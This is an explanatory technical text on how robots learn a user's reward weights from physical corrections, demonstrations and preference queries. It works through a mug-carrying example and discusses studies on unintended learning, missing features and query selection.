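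Making all the weights larger would widen the gap between the two scores without limit. To prevent this, the method also assumes that the user's weights are probably near the robot's starting weights, $w^0$. The best estimate is then the $w$ that maximises

$$\sum_t \big(R(\xi_h^t) - R(\xi_r^t)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert w - w^0 \rVert^2$$

The sum is over every moment $t$ at which the user pushed. Adding the terms assumes that the pushes are independent, meaning that no push depends on what the user did before or plans to do next. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights.

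Since the score is a weighted sum of features, its slope with respect to the weights is just the feature values. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives the update rule:

$$w^{\text{new}} = w^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

A feature's weight goes up if the feature is higher on the intended path than on the robot's path, and down if it is lower. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one correction can move the weights. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the trip.

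This rule can mislead a checker in two ways. The robot applies it at every timestep during a push, so a slow, hesitant push can change the weights more than a quick one that means the same thing. The updates also don't shrink as the weights become more accurate, so if the user keeps pushing down after the robot has already learned to keep its arm low, the weight on closeness to the table keeps rising.

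### What one push teaches the mug robot

Suppose the mug user's weights are still (0.6, 0, 1), so the user wants the mug carried low and level and doesn't care about the laptop. The robot's weights start at (0, 0, 1), and its learning rate is 1. The user presses down on the arm once, and for simplicity the robot updates its weights once.

| Feature | Robot's path | Intended path | Change | Old weight | New weight |
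|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Uprightness | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

The push lowered the mug's average height above the table from 24 cm to 9 cm, as the user wanted. But pressing on a robot arm tends to turn more than one of its joints, and this push also tilted the mug another 18 degrees and moved it 5 cm closer to the laptop. The rule can't distinguish these side effects from the purpose of the push, so the robot has learned to favour being near the laptop and to put less weight on avoiding spills. This is unintended learning, a change in the reward weights caused by an unintended side effect of a correction.

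Because the robot always plans the path with the highest score, even a weight as small as −0.1 determines which path it takes when the paths are otherwise equal. If two paths are equally low and equally level, the robot will now take the one that passes over the laptop, whereas before the push it would have had no preference.

Under the user's own weights, the intended path was still an improvement, scoring 1.12 against 1.02 for the robot's path. If the push had lowered the mug without side effects, the path would have scored 1.32, so the user got only a third of the improvement they wanted. A checker who asks "is this better than before?" would get a truthful yes, even though two of the three weights have moved in the wrong direction.

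More pushes will help if the side effects vary, because random errors tend to cancel out, but not if the arm always tilts the mug the same way when someone presses on it. A second push with the same changes would take the weights to (1.0, −0.2, 0.6).

### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot finds the feature that changed most between the two paths and updates only that feature's weight. In the mug example, closeness to the table changed most, so the weights become (0.5, 0, 1), which is very near the user's own. The robot chooses the feature again at every timestep, so the user can still teach it about several features in one trip.

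In one test, a simulated person wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. When the robot updated every weight, it learned that closeness to the person mattered, and the person had to spend more effort undoing this. The person corrected that robot during 5.24 timesteps on average, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one feature at a time. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two update rules gave the same result.

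Updating only the weight of the feature that changed most fails when a side effect is larger than the intended change. Suppose the user wants the mug slightly lower, and the push changes the features by (0.2, 0, −0.3). Uprightness changed most, so the weights go from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0.7). The robot now gives less weight to keeping the mug upright and has learned nothing about height. Updating every weight would have given (0.2, 0, 0.7), which has the same error in uprightness but includes some of what the user meant about height. Updating only one weight also discards the smaller change when the user wants two at once, such as moving the mug lower and farther from the laptop.

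Which feature "changed most" also depends on how the engineer scaled the features. In the mug example, the height scale covers 30 cm and the laptop scale covers 50 cm. If a push lowers the mug by 10 cm and moves it 15 cm farther from the laptop, the scaled changes are 0.33 and 0.30, so the robot updates the weight on height. If the laptop scale covered 40 cm, the same push would change the laptop feature by 0.375, and the robot would update the weight on that feature instead. Losey and colleagues scaled their features to be equally sensitive, but equal sensitivity is hard to define when one feature is measured in centimetres and another in degrees of tilt.

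A newer remedy is to let the user say what the push was about. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's words into an estimate of which features matter, and the robot uses that estimate to interpret the push. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, this reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with learning from pushes alone or combining pushes and words by simpler rules. The method should work well for a user who could state their preference but hasn't, but it could mislead the robot when the preference is tacit. If the user presses the mug down but talks about the laptop, the robot would link the push to the wrong feature.

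### How well the update works with people

Losey and colleagues ran two user studies with a seven-joint JACO2 arm. In one, they tested whether learning from pushes is better than ignoring them. Ten people with technical backgrounds, none of whom had used this robot before, corrected the arm as it carried a cup. The arm had to learn to keep the cup upright in one task, carry it closer to the table in another, and keep it away from a laptop in a third. Each participant did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control.

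With the learning robot, people pushed with less force and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the target (p < .0001 for each). They also rated the two robots on seven-point scales, where higher is better:

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

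The first three differences aren't surprising, since a robot that can't learn will seem bad at learning. The last row matters more to a checker because it shows that people could teach the robot successfully without finding it any easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would "seem to fall into another mode". The study also couldn't reveal unintended learning, because only one weight was free to change in each task.

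The other study compared the two update rules in a setting where side effects were possible. Twelve people, all but one with a technical background, corrected a robot that had weights for the length of its path, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's tilt. In one task only the table weight started out wrong, and in the other the tilt weight did too. The researchers told participants which rule the robot used and how it worked.

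When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave final weights closer to the correct ones (p < .0001). When only the table weight was wrong, the rule protected the tilt weight, which had been right from the start, but the robot's final plan was farther from the correct height than with the ordinary rule (p < .001). Losey and colleagues suspect that the rule is more useful when there is more to teach. Another possible reason is that whenever a push changed the tilt most, the rule ignored what the push showed about height.

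In both tasks, updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction. Participants noticed, and rated the robot that did this as better at learning what they meant and less likely to need a mistake undone. But the two update rules didn't differ significantly in how successful people felt at teaching, or in how long or how hard they pushed. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a user's feeling of having taught the robot well is a good check on its weights.

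In both studies, the researchers assigned the objectives, and in the study of update rules they also chose features that people would find easy to interpret. They showed participants the desired path before each task, so participants were pushing the arm towards a path they had just seen. The mug user has never seen the path they want and knows only that the current one feels wrong. Their pushes will probably be less accurate, which would make unintended learning more common than it was in these studies.

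The method also cannot learn preferences about timing. It compares the shapes of two paths, so a user who finds the arm too slow near the table cannot teach it to speed up by pushing it. Losey and colleagues say that handling such preferences would require a different way of inferring the intended trajectory.

### Learning from several pushes together

People often fix one problem by temporarily creating another. A user might press the mug down, which tilts it, and then twist it level again. If the twist exactly undoes the tilt, the second update will restore the uprightness weight. Until then, though, the robot plans its path with the wrong weight, and a user who can put up with a slight tilt may never make the second correction.

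Li, Canberk and colleagues studied a severe case of this problem in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021). Two robot arms carried a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table, and participants could push only one arm at a time. To redirect the bag, they had to push one arm, which squeezed or stretched the bag a little, and then push the other to restore its shape. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the second will conclude that the bag's shape isn't important.

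Their method evaluates the whole sequence of pushes together. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the scores of all the paths the pushes produced, counting recent ones more heavily, and subtracts the user's total effort. It then compares the result with the highest total that the same number of pushes could have achieved under those weights. If the two totals are close, those weights become more probable.

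Nine people tried this, and the robot had to work out which of three sets of weights they had been assigned. It was right 82% of the time when it used the whole sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each push as independent, which was no better than guessing (33%). The advantage of using the whole sequence may be smaller for the mug robot, which has only one arm. In a separate online simulation with 15 people, using only the final path worked about as well when there was only one robot to correct.

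### Learning from when the user steps in

The timing of a push is also evidence of what the user prefers, because they have usually watched the arm and tolerated its motion for a while before stepping in. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used records of 120 people supervising a seven-joint arm as it put shapes into matching holes, and tried to predict when each person would intervene. A model using seven features of the motion so far, including its direction and how easy its goal was to guess, did better than one using only the path's efficiency. The simpler model reflects a common assumption in the field that people become more likely to intervene as the robot's path gets worse by a single measure.

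Many people in that data set waited until the arm had almost finished, when there was little motion left to learn from. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used only the 876 corrections that began within the first 90% of the planned motion. The method turns each correction into many small comparisons. It assumes that each moment before the push was slightly worse than the previous one, since the person was getting closer to stepping in. For the period after the push, it pairs 30 points on the corrected path with 30 points on the rest of the planned path and assumes that the corrected point is better in each pair. A separate neural network learns a score from each of these two sets of comparisons.

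The scores learned from before the push were best at forecasting when someone would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. The scores learned from after the push were good at identifying which hole the person had in mind. Using both sets of scores worked well for both tasks, including for people whose corrections the networks hadn't been trained on. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the scores over time, the forecasts got worse for five of the six models, which suggests the models were using a trend in the scores leading up to the push.

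Weighted sums of features were much worse than neural networks at identifying the goal. With the point-by-point comparisons, the error was 1.57 for a weighted sum and 0.07 for a network, where 0 is perfect. A list of three weights like the mug robot's may therefore be too simple to describe what people want, though it is much easier to inspect than a network.

Learning from the seconds before a push is appealing for tacit preferences because it captures growing dissatisfaction that the user may not be able to describe. But it assumes the user was watching the robot. If they look up from their email, see the mug over the laptop and grab the arm, the method will treat the robot's behavior as having steadily worsened over the previous few seconds. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so we don't know whether doing so would lead to fewer corrections.

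### Correcting the room instead of the robot

A push changes many features at once because it changes the robot's motion. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) avoid this by having the robot repeat the same movement while the user rearranges the objects around it until the movement is acceptable. The height, the tilt and the length of the path stay the same, so only the object that moved can explain the edit.

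They tested this with a laptop and a cup side by side on a table, where the robot had to avoid the laptop but not the cup. When the examples consisted of moving the arm away, all the models they tried learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally been, rather than the laptop itself. When the examples consisted of moving the laptop away, a model that described each object by its position relative to the robot's gripper learned roughly the right thing. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method still failed to connect the preference with the laptop. The researchers made all the examples themselves and haven't yet run a user study, so it isn't clear whether people would find this a natural way to correct a robot.

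This could be a good way for the mug user to check what the robot has learned, as well as to teach it. They can slide the laptop to the other end of the table and watch the same trip again, without having to put anything into words. If the trip still feels wrong, the laptop probably isn't the reason. They would still have to push the arm to teach the robot how high to carry the mug, because raising the table isn't practical.

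### Where the assumptions can fail

Some of the best evidence on how people correct robots comes from *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts at putting shapes into holes. Participants thought the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half.

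People corrected the better robot in 9.8% of the attempts where it would have succeeded without help, compared with 2.0% for the worse one. They also did not correct the worse robot in 11.3% of the attempts where it was going to fail, compared with 2.8% for the better one. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. If so, a household robot may receive more unnecessary pushes as it improves, and each one will still change its weights.

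The study also found only a weak link between how much effort people put into a correction and how precise it was. That is a problem for the update rule, which changes the weights more when the push is harder.

The rule depends on four assumptions, and a checker can look for signs that each has failed:

| Assumption | What could break it | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| The user meant every change the push caused | Pressing the mug down also tilts it | Weights drift on features the user shows no interest in, and later pushes undo earlier ones |
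| The intended path is better than the robot's | The user bumps the arm, or corrects a path that was fine | Shown both paths later, the user picks the robot's original one |
| The robot's features cover what the user cares about | The user is annoyed by the arm's speed, which no feature measures | Pushes continue but the weights never settle, or no set of weights explains most of the pushes |
| Pushes are independent of each other | The user presses the mug down, then twists it level | The weights swing back and forth within one trip, and learning from the whole sequence gives a different answer |

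## Finding what the corrections and demonstrations left out

After a few pushes from its user, the mug robot might have the weights (0.5, 0, 1). The weight for distance from the laptop started at 0, and a robot that updates one feature at a time may never have changed it, so the 0 may not mean the user is indifferent to the laptop. So before asking the user anything, a checker should go through the corrections and demonstrations the robot already has and work out which weights they support.

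### Why a weight can be near zero

The user may not care about the feature, in which case the weight is right.

A user may care about a feature but not attend to it while teaching. Someone guiding a robot arm across a table while keeping a mug level may not pay attention to a nearby laptop. A feature is called underspecified if it matters to the user but their corrections or demonstrations taught it poorly.

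The remaining possibility is that the robot has no feature for something the user cares about. A user may want the mug kept away from their lap, but the mug robot has no feature for distance to the lap, which has the same effect as giving that distance a weight of exactly zero. A missing feature can also distort the other weights, because the robot will attribute pushes away from the lap to height, tilt or the laptop.

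Indifference and inattention produce the same data. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter, $\beta_i$, for how reliably the person attends to it. The probability of a demonstration is then

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto e^{\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(\xi)}$$

The weight and the attention appear only as a product. A user who doesn't care about the laptop might have a weight of 0 and an attention of 5, while a user who cares a lot but never looked at it might have a weight of 0.8 and an attention of 0. Both products are 0, so both users would produce any given set of demonstrations with the same probability, and more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, somebody has to direct the user's attention to the laptop, ask about it, or assume something about what people generally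 want.

### Detecting a missing feature

A missing feature is sometimes easier to detect, because it can make a sensible push look irrational. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this apparent irrationality as a warning that the robot's hypothesis space may be misspecified. The hypothesis space is the set of preferences the robot can represent, and it is misspecified when the user's preference isn't in it. A full posterior doesn't solve this problem, because it only compares the robot's hypotheses with each other and can't show that all of them are wrong.

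Earlier methods usually fixed $\beta$ in advance. This one estimates it for each correction, and a low value means that no setting of the weights explains the push well. The estimate compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u_H$ is the user's push, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest equivalent push, $k$ is the number of joints the push can turn, and $\lambda$ is how much the user minds the effort. Suppose the arm has seven joints and $\lambda$ is 1. The user presses the mug down with a push of size 5, and the gentlest push that would lower it as much has size 4.9. The estimate is 7 divided by 2 × (25 − 24.01), or about 3.5. On another trip, with the laptop in another room, the user pushes sideways just as hard to keep the mug off their lap.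 The robot's features capture only a slight drop in the mug's height, which a push of size 1 could have achieved. The estimate is then 7 divided by 2 × (25 − 1), or about 0.15.

The robot then learns less from pushes it can't explain:

$$w^{\text{new}} = w^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,p\,\big(\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

This is the ordinary update rule multiplied by an extra factor, $p$, which is roughly the probability that the robot's features explain the push. If $p$ is 0.1, a push that would have raised the weight on closeness to the table by 0.5 raises it by only 0.05. To convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and compared the values of $\hat\beta$ for pushes the features could explain with the values for pushes they couldn't.

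They tested this with 12 people who corrected a real arm carrying a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ ended closer to the correct behaviour than one that learned fully from every push (p = .001). When the feature was present, the two did equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning (p = .0046). They did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because it still had no way to represent what they were trying to teach.

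A low $\hat\beta$ can mean that the robot lacks a feature or that it has a wrong model of how people move, and the method cannot distinguish the two. In a separate test, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to demonstrate carrying a cup close to the table, which the robot had a feature for. The mathematically best path lowered the cup at once and carried it just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, because that is a more natural way to move a cup, so the robot treated a single demonstration as noise. It identified the right feature only after combining all 12.

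A high value doesn't prove that the features are complete either. In one case, the robot had no feature for the cup's distance from a person's body. When people demonstrated keeping the cup away from themselves, some of their paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop. Such correlations are hard to catch without changing the room. The problem gets worse with a more flexible model, because some setting of it will fit almost any push. A neural network may therefore predict a user's corrections better than a model with three weights, while making it harder to detect that it has learned the wrong preference.

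Damping protects the weights but can also hide a missing preference. If the mug robot discounts twenty pushes about the user's lap, its weights will look stable, and a checker who sees only the weights will think the user is content. The robot should therefore record the pushes it discounts. If many of them point the same way, the robot has probably missed something the user cares about.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

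Once the robot has detected a gap, the user can try to fill it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot stops and asks for "feature traces" when $\hat\beta$ is low. To give one, the user moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away, then repeat this in other directions and at other heights.

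The robot trains a small neural network to give each point on a trace a higher value than the points after it. A trace of 39 points provides 741 such comparisons. The robot also trains the network to give all the traces similar starting values and similar ending values. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and goes back to the push it couldn't explain.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds each taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. The features they taught were far more accurate than untrained ones and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = .0964), though twelve people may have been too few to detect a difference. People who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result. This is more encouraging than the result of the update-rule study by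 Losey and colleagues, in which people felt about equally successful whichever rule the robot used.

The method could suit tacit preferences because giving a trace takes no words. The mug user could put the arm where it feels worst and move it until it feels fine. But the method assumes that people know which aspect of the motion they were just correcting, and the mug user may not. If they move the arm down and away from the laptop at the same time, the new feature will mix the two. Bobu and colleagues told participants which features to teach, and acknowledge that they still need to test features people know only implicitly. They also suspect that people wouldn't know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach so that a person teaches every feature separately before teaching the robot how to combine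 them, which requires them to know even more about what their preference consists of.

Newer methods let the user describe the problem instead. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model edits the robot's list of features after a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" It can add distance from the laptop, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove a feature that no longer seems relevant, such as distance from a bowl. Twelve people who typed corrections to a simulated arm rated the method better at understanding their intent than one that could only add features (p = .006) and one that could only remove them (p = .031).

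The researchers had set widely shared preferences in advance, though, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They report that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences because it relies on the language model's common sense. If the mug user says "laptop" when the real problem is height, the robot might start avoiding phones and calculators too, and even drop the height feature as irrelevant. A checker should treat each edit as a guess about the user that still needs testing.

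### Detecting a neglected feature

If the robot already has the right feature, the question is whether the user's teaching covered it. Merker and colleagues look for the answer in how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. People tend to keep a feature at similar values when they attend to it, and let it drift when they don't. For $n$ demonstrations, the variance of feature $i$ is

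$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i(\xi_j) - \bar\phi_i\big)^2$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the feature's average value. Suppose the mug user guides the arm through the trip five times:

| Feature | Values in the five demonstrations | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | 0.75, 0.80, 0.70, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.00175 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.20, 0.90, 0.50, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.08200 |
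| Uprightness | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.94 | 0.00025 |

The laptop feature varies by far the most, but that alone doesn't show that the user neglected it, because some features naturally vary more than others. Almost everyone keeps a full mug roughly upright, while distance from the laptop depends on where each trip starts and ends.

To find out what counts as high, Merker and colleagues simulated people who attended to every possible combination of features. For each feature, they collected the variances from simulated people who attended to it and from those who ignored it, giving two reference distributions that show how typical an observed variance is of each group. If a variance of 0.082 is eight times as common among people who ignored the laptop as among those who attended to it, and the robot starts from even odds, the probability that this user's demonstrations neglected the laptop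 is 8/9, or about 89%. The full method compares every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable one.

A user who doesn't care about the laptop would produce the same high variance, so the robot also needs to estimate which features are likely to matter. Merker and colleagues give a language model a description of the task and use it to judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. In one simulation, they added distances from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Filtering out such features stopped the robot from asking the user unnecessary questions. It also kept the calculation manageable, since four features have only 16 possible subsets and eight have 256.

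However, the filter may work badly for tacit preferences. The model is prompted to reject any feature whose importance is unclear, and a preference that the user can't explain may well be classed as unimportant if the model goes by typical people. If the mug user dislikes having the handle point towards them, the filter would probably reject handle direction, so the robot would never ask about it. The checker should keep a list of the rejected features and go back to it if the user keeps correcting the robot.

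### Asking for better demonstrations

Once the robot has found a doubtful feature, it names it. It says, for instance, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for demonstrations that focus on that. Because the user now knows what to attend to, the robot should interpret the new demonstrations differently from the old ones. It fits one set of weights to all of them, but assumes different levels of attention:

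| Feature | Attention in old demonstrations | Attention in new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | High | Low |
| Distance from laptop | Low | High |
| Uprightness | High | Low |

The old demonstrations therefore mostly determine the weights for height and uprightness, and the new ones mostly determine the weight for the laptop. Without this separation, a user who let the mug tilt while concentrating on the laptop would accidentally teach the robot that tilting is fine.

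Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people, who guided a real Franka arm as it held a mug. Each person taught the robot under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without giving any guidance, first carried out the path it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations when the poorly taught feature was distance from a person and three when it was distance from the laptop. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the robot's choice of paths improved. On their normalised scale, a change of 1 would cover the whole gap between the worst and best paths available.

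| Condition | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot's behaviour | −0.016 |
| Explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < .001 for each), but it beat no guidance by only about 4% of the scale. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse, so a checker shouldn't assume that more teaching will fix a doubtful weight.

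Much of the benefit seems to come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers gave the old and new demonstrations from the explanation condition the same weighting, the change was −0.017, about as bad as having no guidance. When they weighted old and new demonstrations separately in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. They reasonably point out that only the explanation gives the robot good reason to believe that the user was focusing on the named feature. Still, the result suggests that knowing which feature is doubtful may help the robot more than telling the user does.

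The explanation changed what people demonstrated. Most of those who received it reported emphasising the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the problem. People given the explanation also became less consistent about the other features, as one would expect if they were concentrating on one. But their average distance from the laptop was almost the same as without guidance (0.380 versus 0.378), while the spread between people more than doubled. Merker and colleagues think the request was ambiguous. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" to mean that they should show a comfortable working distance, and others moved as far away as they could. A better request might show two distances as well as naming the feature.

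The study also leaves out the hardest parts of the problem. The explanation always named the right feature, because the researchers knew which one it was, so the study didn't test how people respond to a wrong diagnosis. The researchers also assigned participants objectives that included staying away from the laptop, so none were supposed to be indifferent to it. The study therefore can't show whether the request separates people who don't care about a feature from people who forgot to teach it.

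### Auditing the laptop weight

The audit of the mug robot should start with the pushes. If none of them changed the laptop weight, its 0 is just the starting value. The checker should then look at $\hat\beta$ for each push. If most of the values are high, the robot's existing features explain the pushes reasonably well, and there is no particular sign of a missing feature.

The variance test needs complete demonstrations, and Merker and colleagues didn't try it on pushes. Applying it to the intended trajectories would probably mislead the checker, because these are mostly the robot's own path with a bend in it. If the robot passes the laptop at the same distance on every trip, most of the corrected paths will too, whether or not the user has ever noticed the laptop. Asking the user to guide the arm through the whole trip several times is safer.

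The five demonstrations above would lead the robot to flag the laptop, and the language model would probably also predict that people want to keep coffee away from electronics. This is a false alarm, because the user's true weight for the laptop in this example is 0. It does harm only if the request for more demonstrations affects what the user does. A user who hears that the robot is uncertain about the laptop may steer well clear of it simply because that seems like the sensible thing to show. The robot then interprets this as the behavior of someone attending closely to the laptop, and learns a positive weight for a preference the user never had.

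Merker and colleagues suggest first asking the user whether the feature matters. That would work for a preference the user can state, but the answer may be unreliable if the preference is tacit. It is probably better to treat the flag as a reason to test the laptop weight, and not change it until there is more evidence.

False alarms can also erase something the robot has learned correctly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose which comparisons to show the user, and resets a flagged feature's weight to zero before asking. In simulation, wrongly flagging a well-taught feature made the robot perform worse until the answers had replaced the lost information. If the mug robot wrongly flagged closeness to the table, it would lose the weight of 0.5 it had learned and might go back to carrying the mug too high. Saving the old weight until the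 robot has the new evidence would make this mistake easier to undo.

The variance test can also miss a problem, because a habit or physical limitation can keep a feature steady without the user wanting it steady. Suppose the user always sits at the left end of the table, with the laptop at the right. Every demonstration stays about 40 cm from the laptop, so the variance is low and the robot concludes that the user was attending to that distance, when they were just taking the shortest way to their chair. A stiff shoulder could also keep the height steady.

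To check for this, the user can move the laptop next to their usual path and guide the arm through the trip again. If they go around the laptop, they probably care about it. If they carry the mug right past it, the earlier distance was probably a habit, though they may have been concentrating on keeping the mug level.

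## Choosing which behaviours to ask the user to compare

The audit of the mug robot left its learned weight for the laptop in doubt, and the user may be unable to say whether the laptop matters to them. They can still choose between two paths. In a preference query, the robot shows the user two or more trajectories and asks which one they prefer. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed choosing these queries automatically, because people often find it hard to demonstrate or score a complicated motion. A choice between two paths can settle at most one yes-or-no question, so the robot has to pick its pairs carefully.

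### The questioning loop

To choose questions, the robot needs a posterior over the weights, and not just the single best estimate that it keeps when it learns from pushes. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of weights from the posterior, so that more probable weights turn up more often.
2. Score many candidate pairs of paths by how much the user's answer should reveal about those weights.
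3. Show the user the best pair and record their choice.
4. Update the posterior, and stop if no remaining question is worth asking.

The update is Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid q, Q) \propto P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(w)$$

Here $Q$ is the pair, $q$ is the path the user chose, and $P(q \mid Q, w)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice given weights $w$. Weights that predicted the choice become more probable relative to the others.

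In simulations for *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), the robot picked each question from 500,000 candidate pairs. It chose one question at a time because working out the best whole sequence would take far too long. The paper proves that a robot choosing this way learns at least 90% as much as it would from the best possible sequence, provided it asks about 2.3 times as many questions.

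### Volume removal and information gain

Sadigh and colleagues scored each pair by how much volume the answer should remove from the space of possible weights. Every answer makes some weights less probable, and the volume removed is the amount of probability the robot expects to cut away. For two paths, this is

$$V(Q) = 1 - P(A)^2 - P(B)^2$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the chances that the user picks each path, averaged over the sampled weights. The score is highest, at 0.5, when the robot expects each answer half the time.

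Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical paths. The user can only guess between them, so each answer has a 50% chance and the robot learns nothing from it. Near-identical paths have almost the same problem. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with no speed up to 10 metres per second ruled out, might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The researchers argue that volume removal worked in earlier experiments only because the search for the best pair tends to get stuck on some other pair first.

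They proposed using information gain instead:

$$I(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid Q, w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which path the user will pick. The second is how unsure the user would be when answering, averaged over the sampled weights. A pair scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the user could give it confidently. Two identical paths score 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible.

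Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria with 15 people in driving and object-tossing simulations and 12 people watching a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each method. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task (p < .005). In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions (p < .05). However, the researchers first had participants rank plain-language descriptions of the features to encourage consistent answers. A user with a tacit preference couldn't rank features reliably, and trying to might change their choices.

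### Two questions about the laptop

Suppose the robot has narrowed the laptop weight to two equally likely values, +1 (the user wants the mug far from the laptop) and −1 (the user wants it close). The rationality parameter, $\beta$, is 5. The robot considers two paths that differ by 0.5 in distance from the laptop and are otherwise the same.

The scores of the two paths differ by 0.5, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 2.5. The user therefore picks the path that suits their weight with probability $1/(1+e^{-2.5})$, or about 0.92. The robot assigns each answer a probability of one half, so its uncertainty about the answer is one bit. The user's uncertainty is the entropy of a 92–8 split, about 0.39 bits. The expected information from the question is the difference, 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits.

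Volume removal would give this pair a score of 0.5, the same as two identical paths. If two paths are equally far from the laptop, comparing them gives no information about the laptop weight, however much they differ in height, because weights of +1 and −1 predict the same answer.

| Difference in laptop distance | Chance the answer fits the user's weight | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
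| 0.1 | 62% | 0.04 bits |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.61 bits |
| 1 | 99% | 0.94 bits |

In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people's answers also become unreliable when the options have too little in common. In their model, a person judges an option less precisely the further it is from their ideal, so the best pair is a moderate distance apart, whereas the table suggests always showing the two most different paths possible. They tested the model on simulated users and an existing set of judgements about text summaries, so it isn't yet clear how well it describes people watching a robot. The model is plausible for the mug, though, because a path straight over the laptop and one half a metre around it would probably also differ in length, duration and how close the arm comes to the user.

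### When to stop asking

Each question takes up some of the user's time and patience. Bıyık and colleagues give every question a cost, $c(Q)$, and have the robot continue only while

$$\max_Q \big[I(Q) - c(Q)\big] \ge 0$$

It is provably best for the robot to stop asking questions when it wouldn't learn enough from any single question to justify asking it. The robot can't learn more from a series of questions than the sum of what it would learn from each one alone, so no series would be worth asking either.

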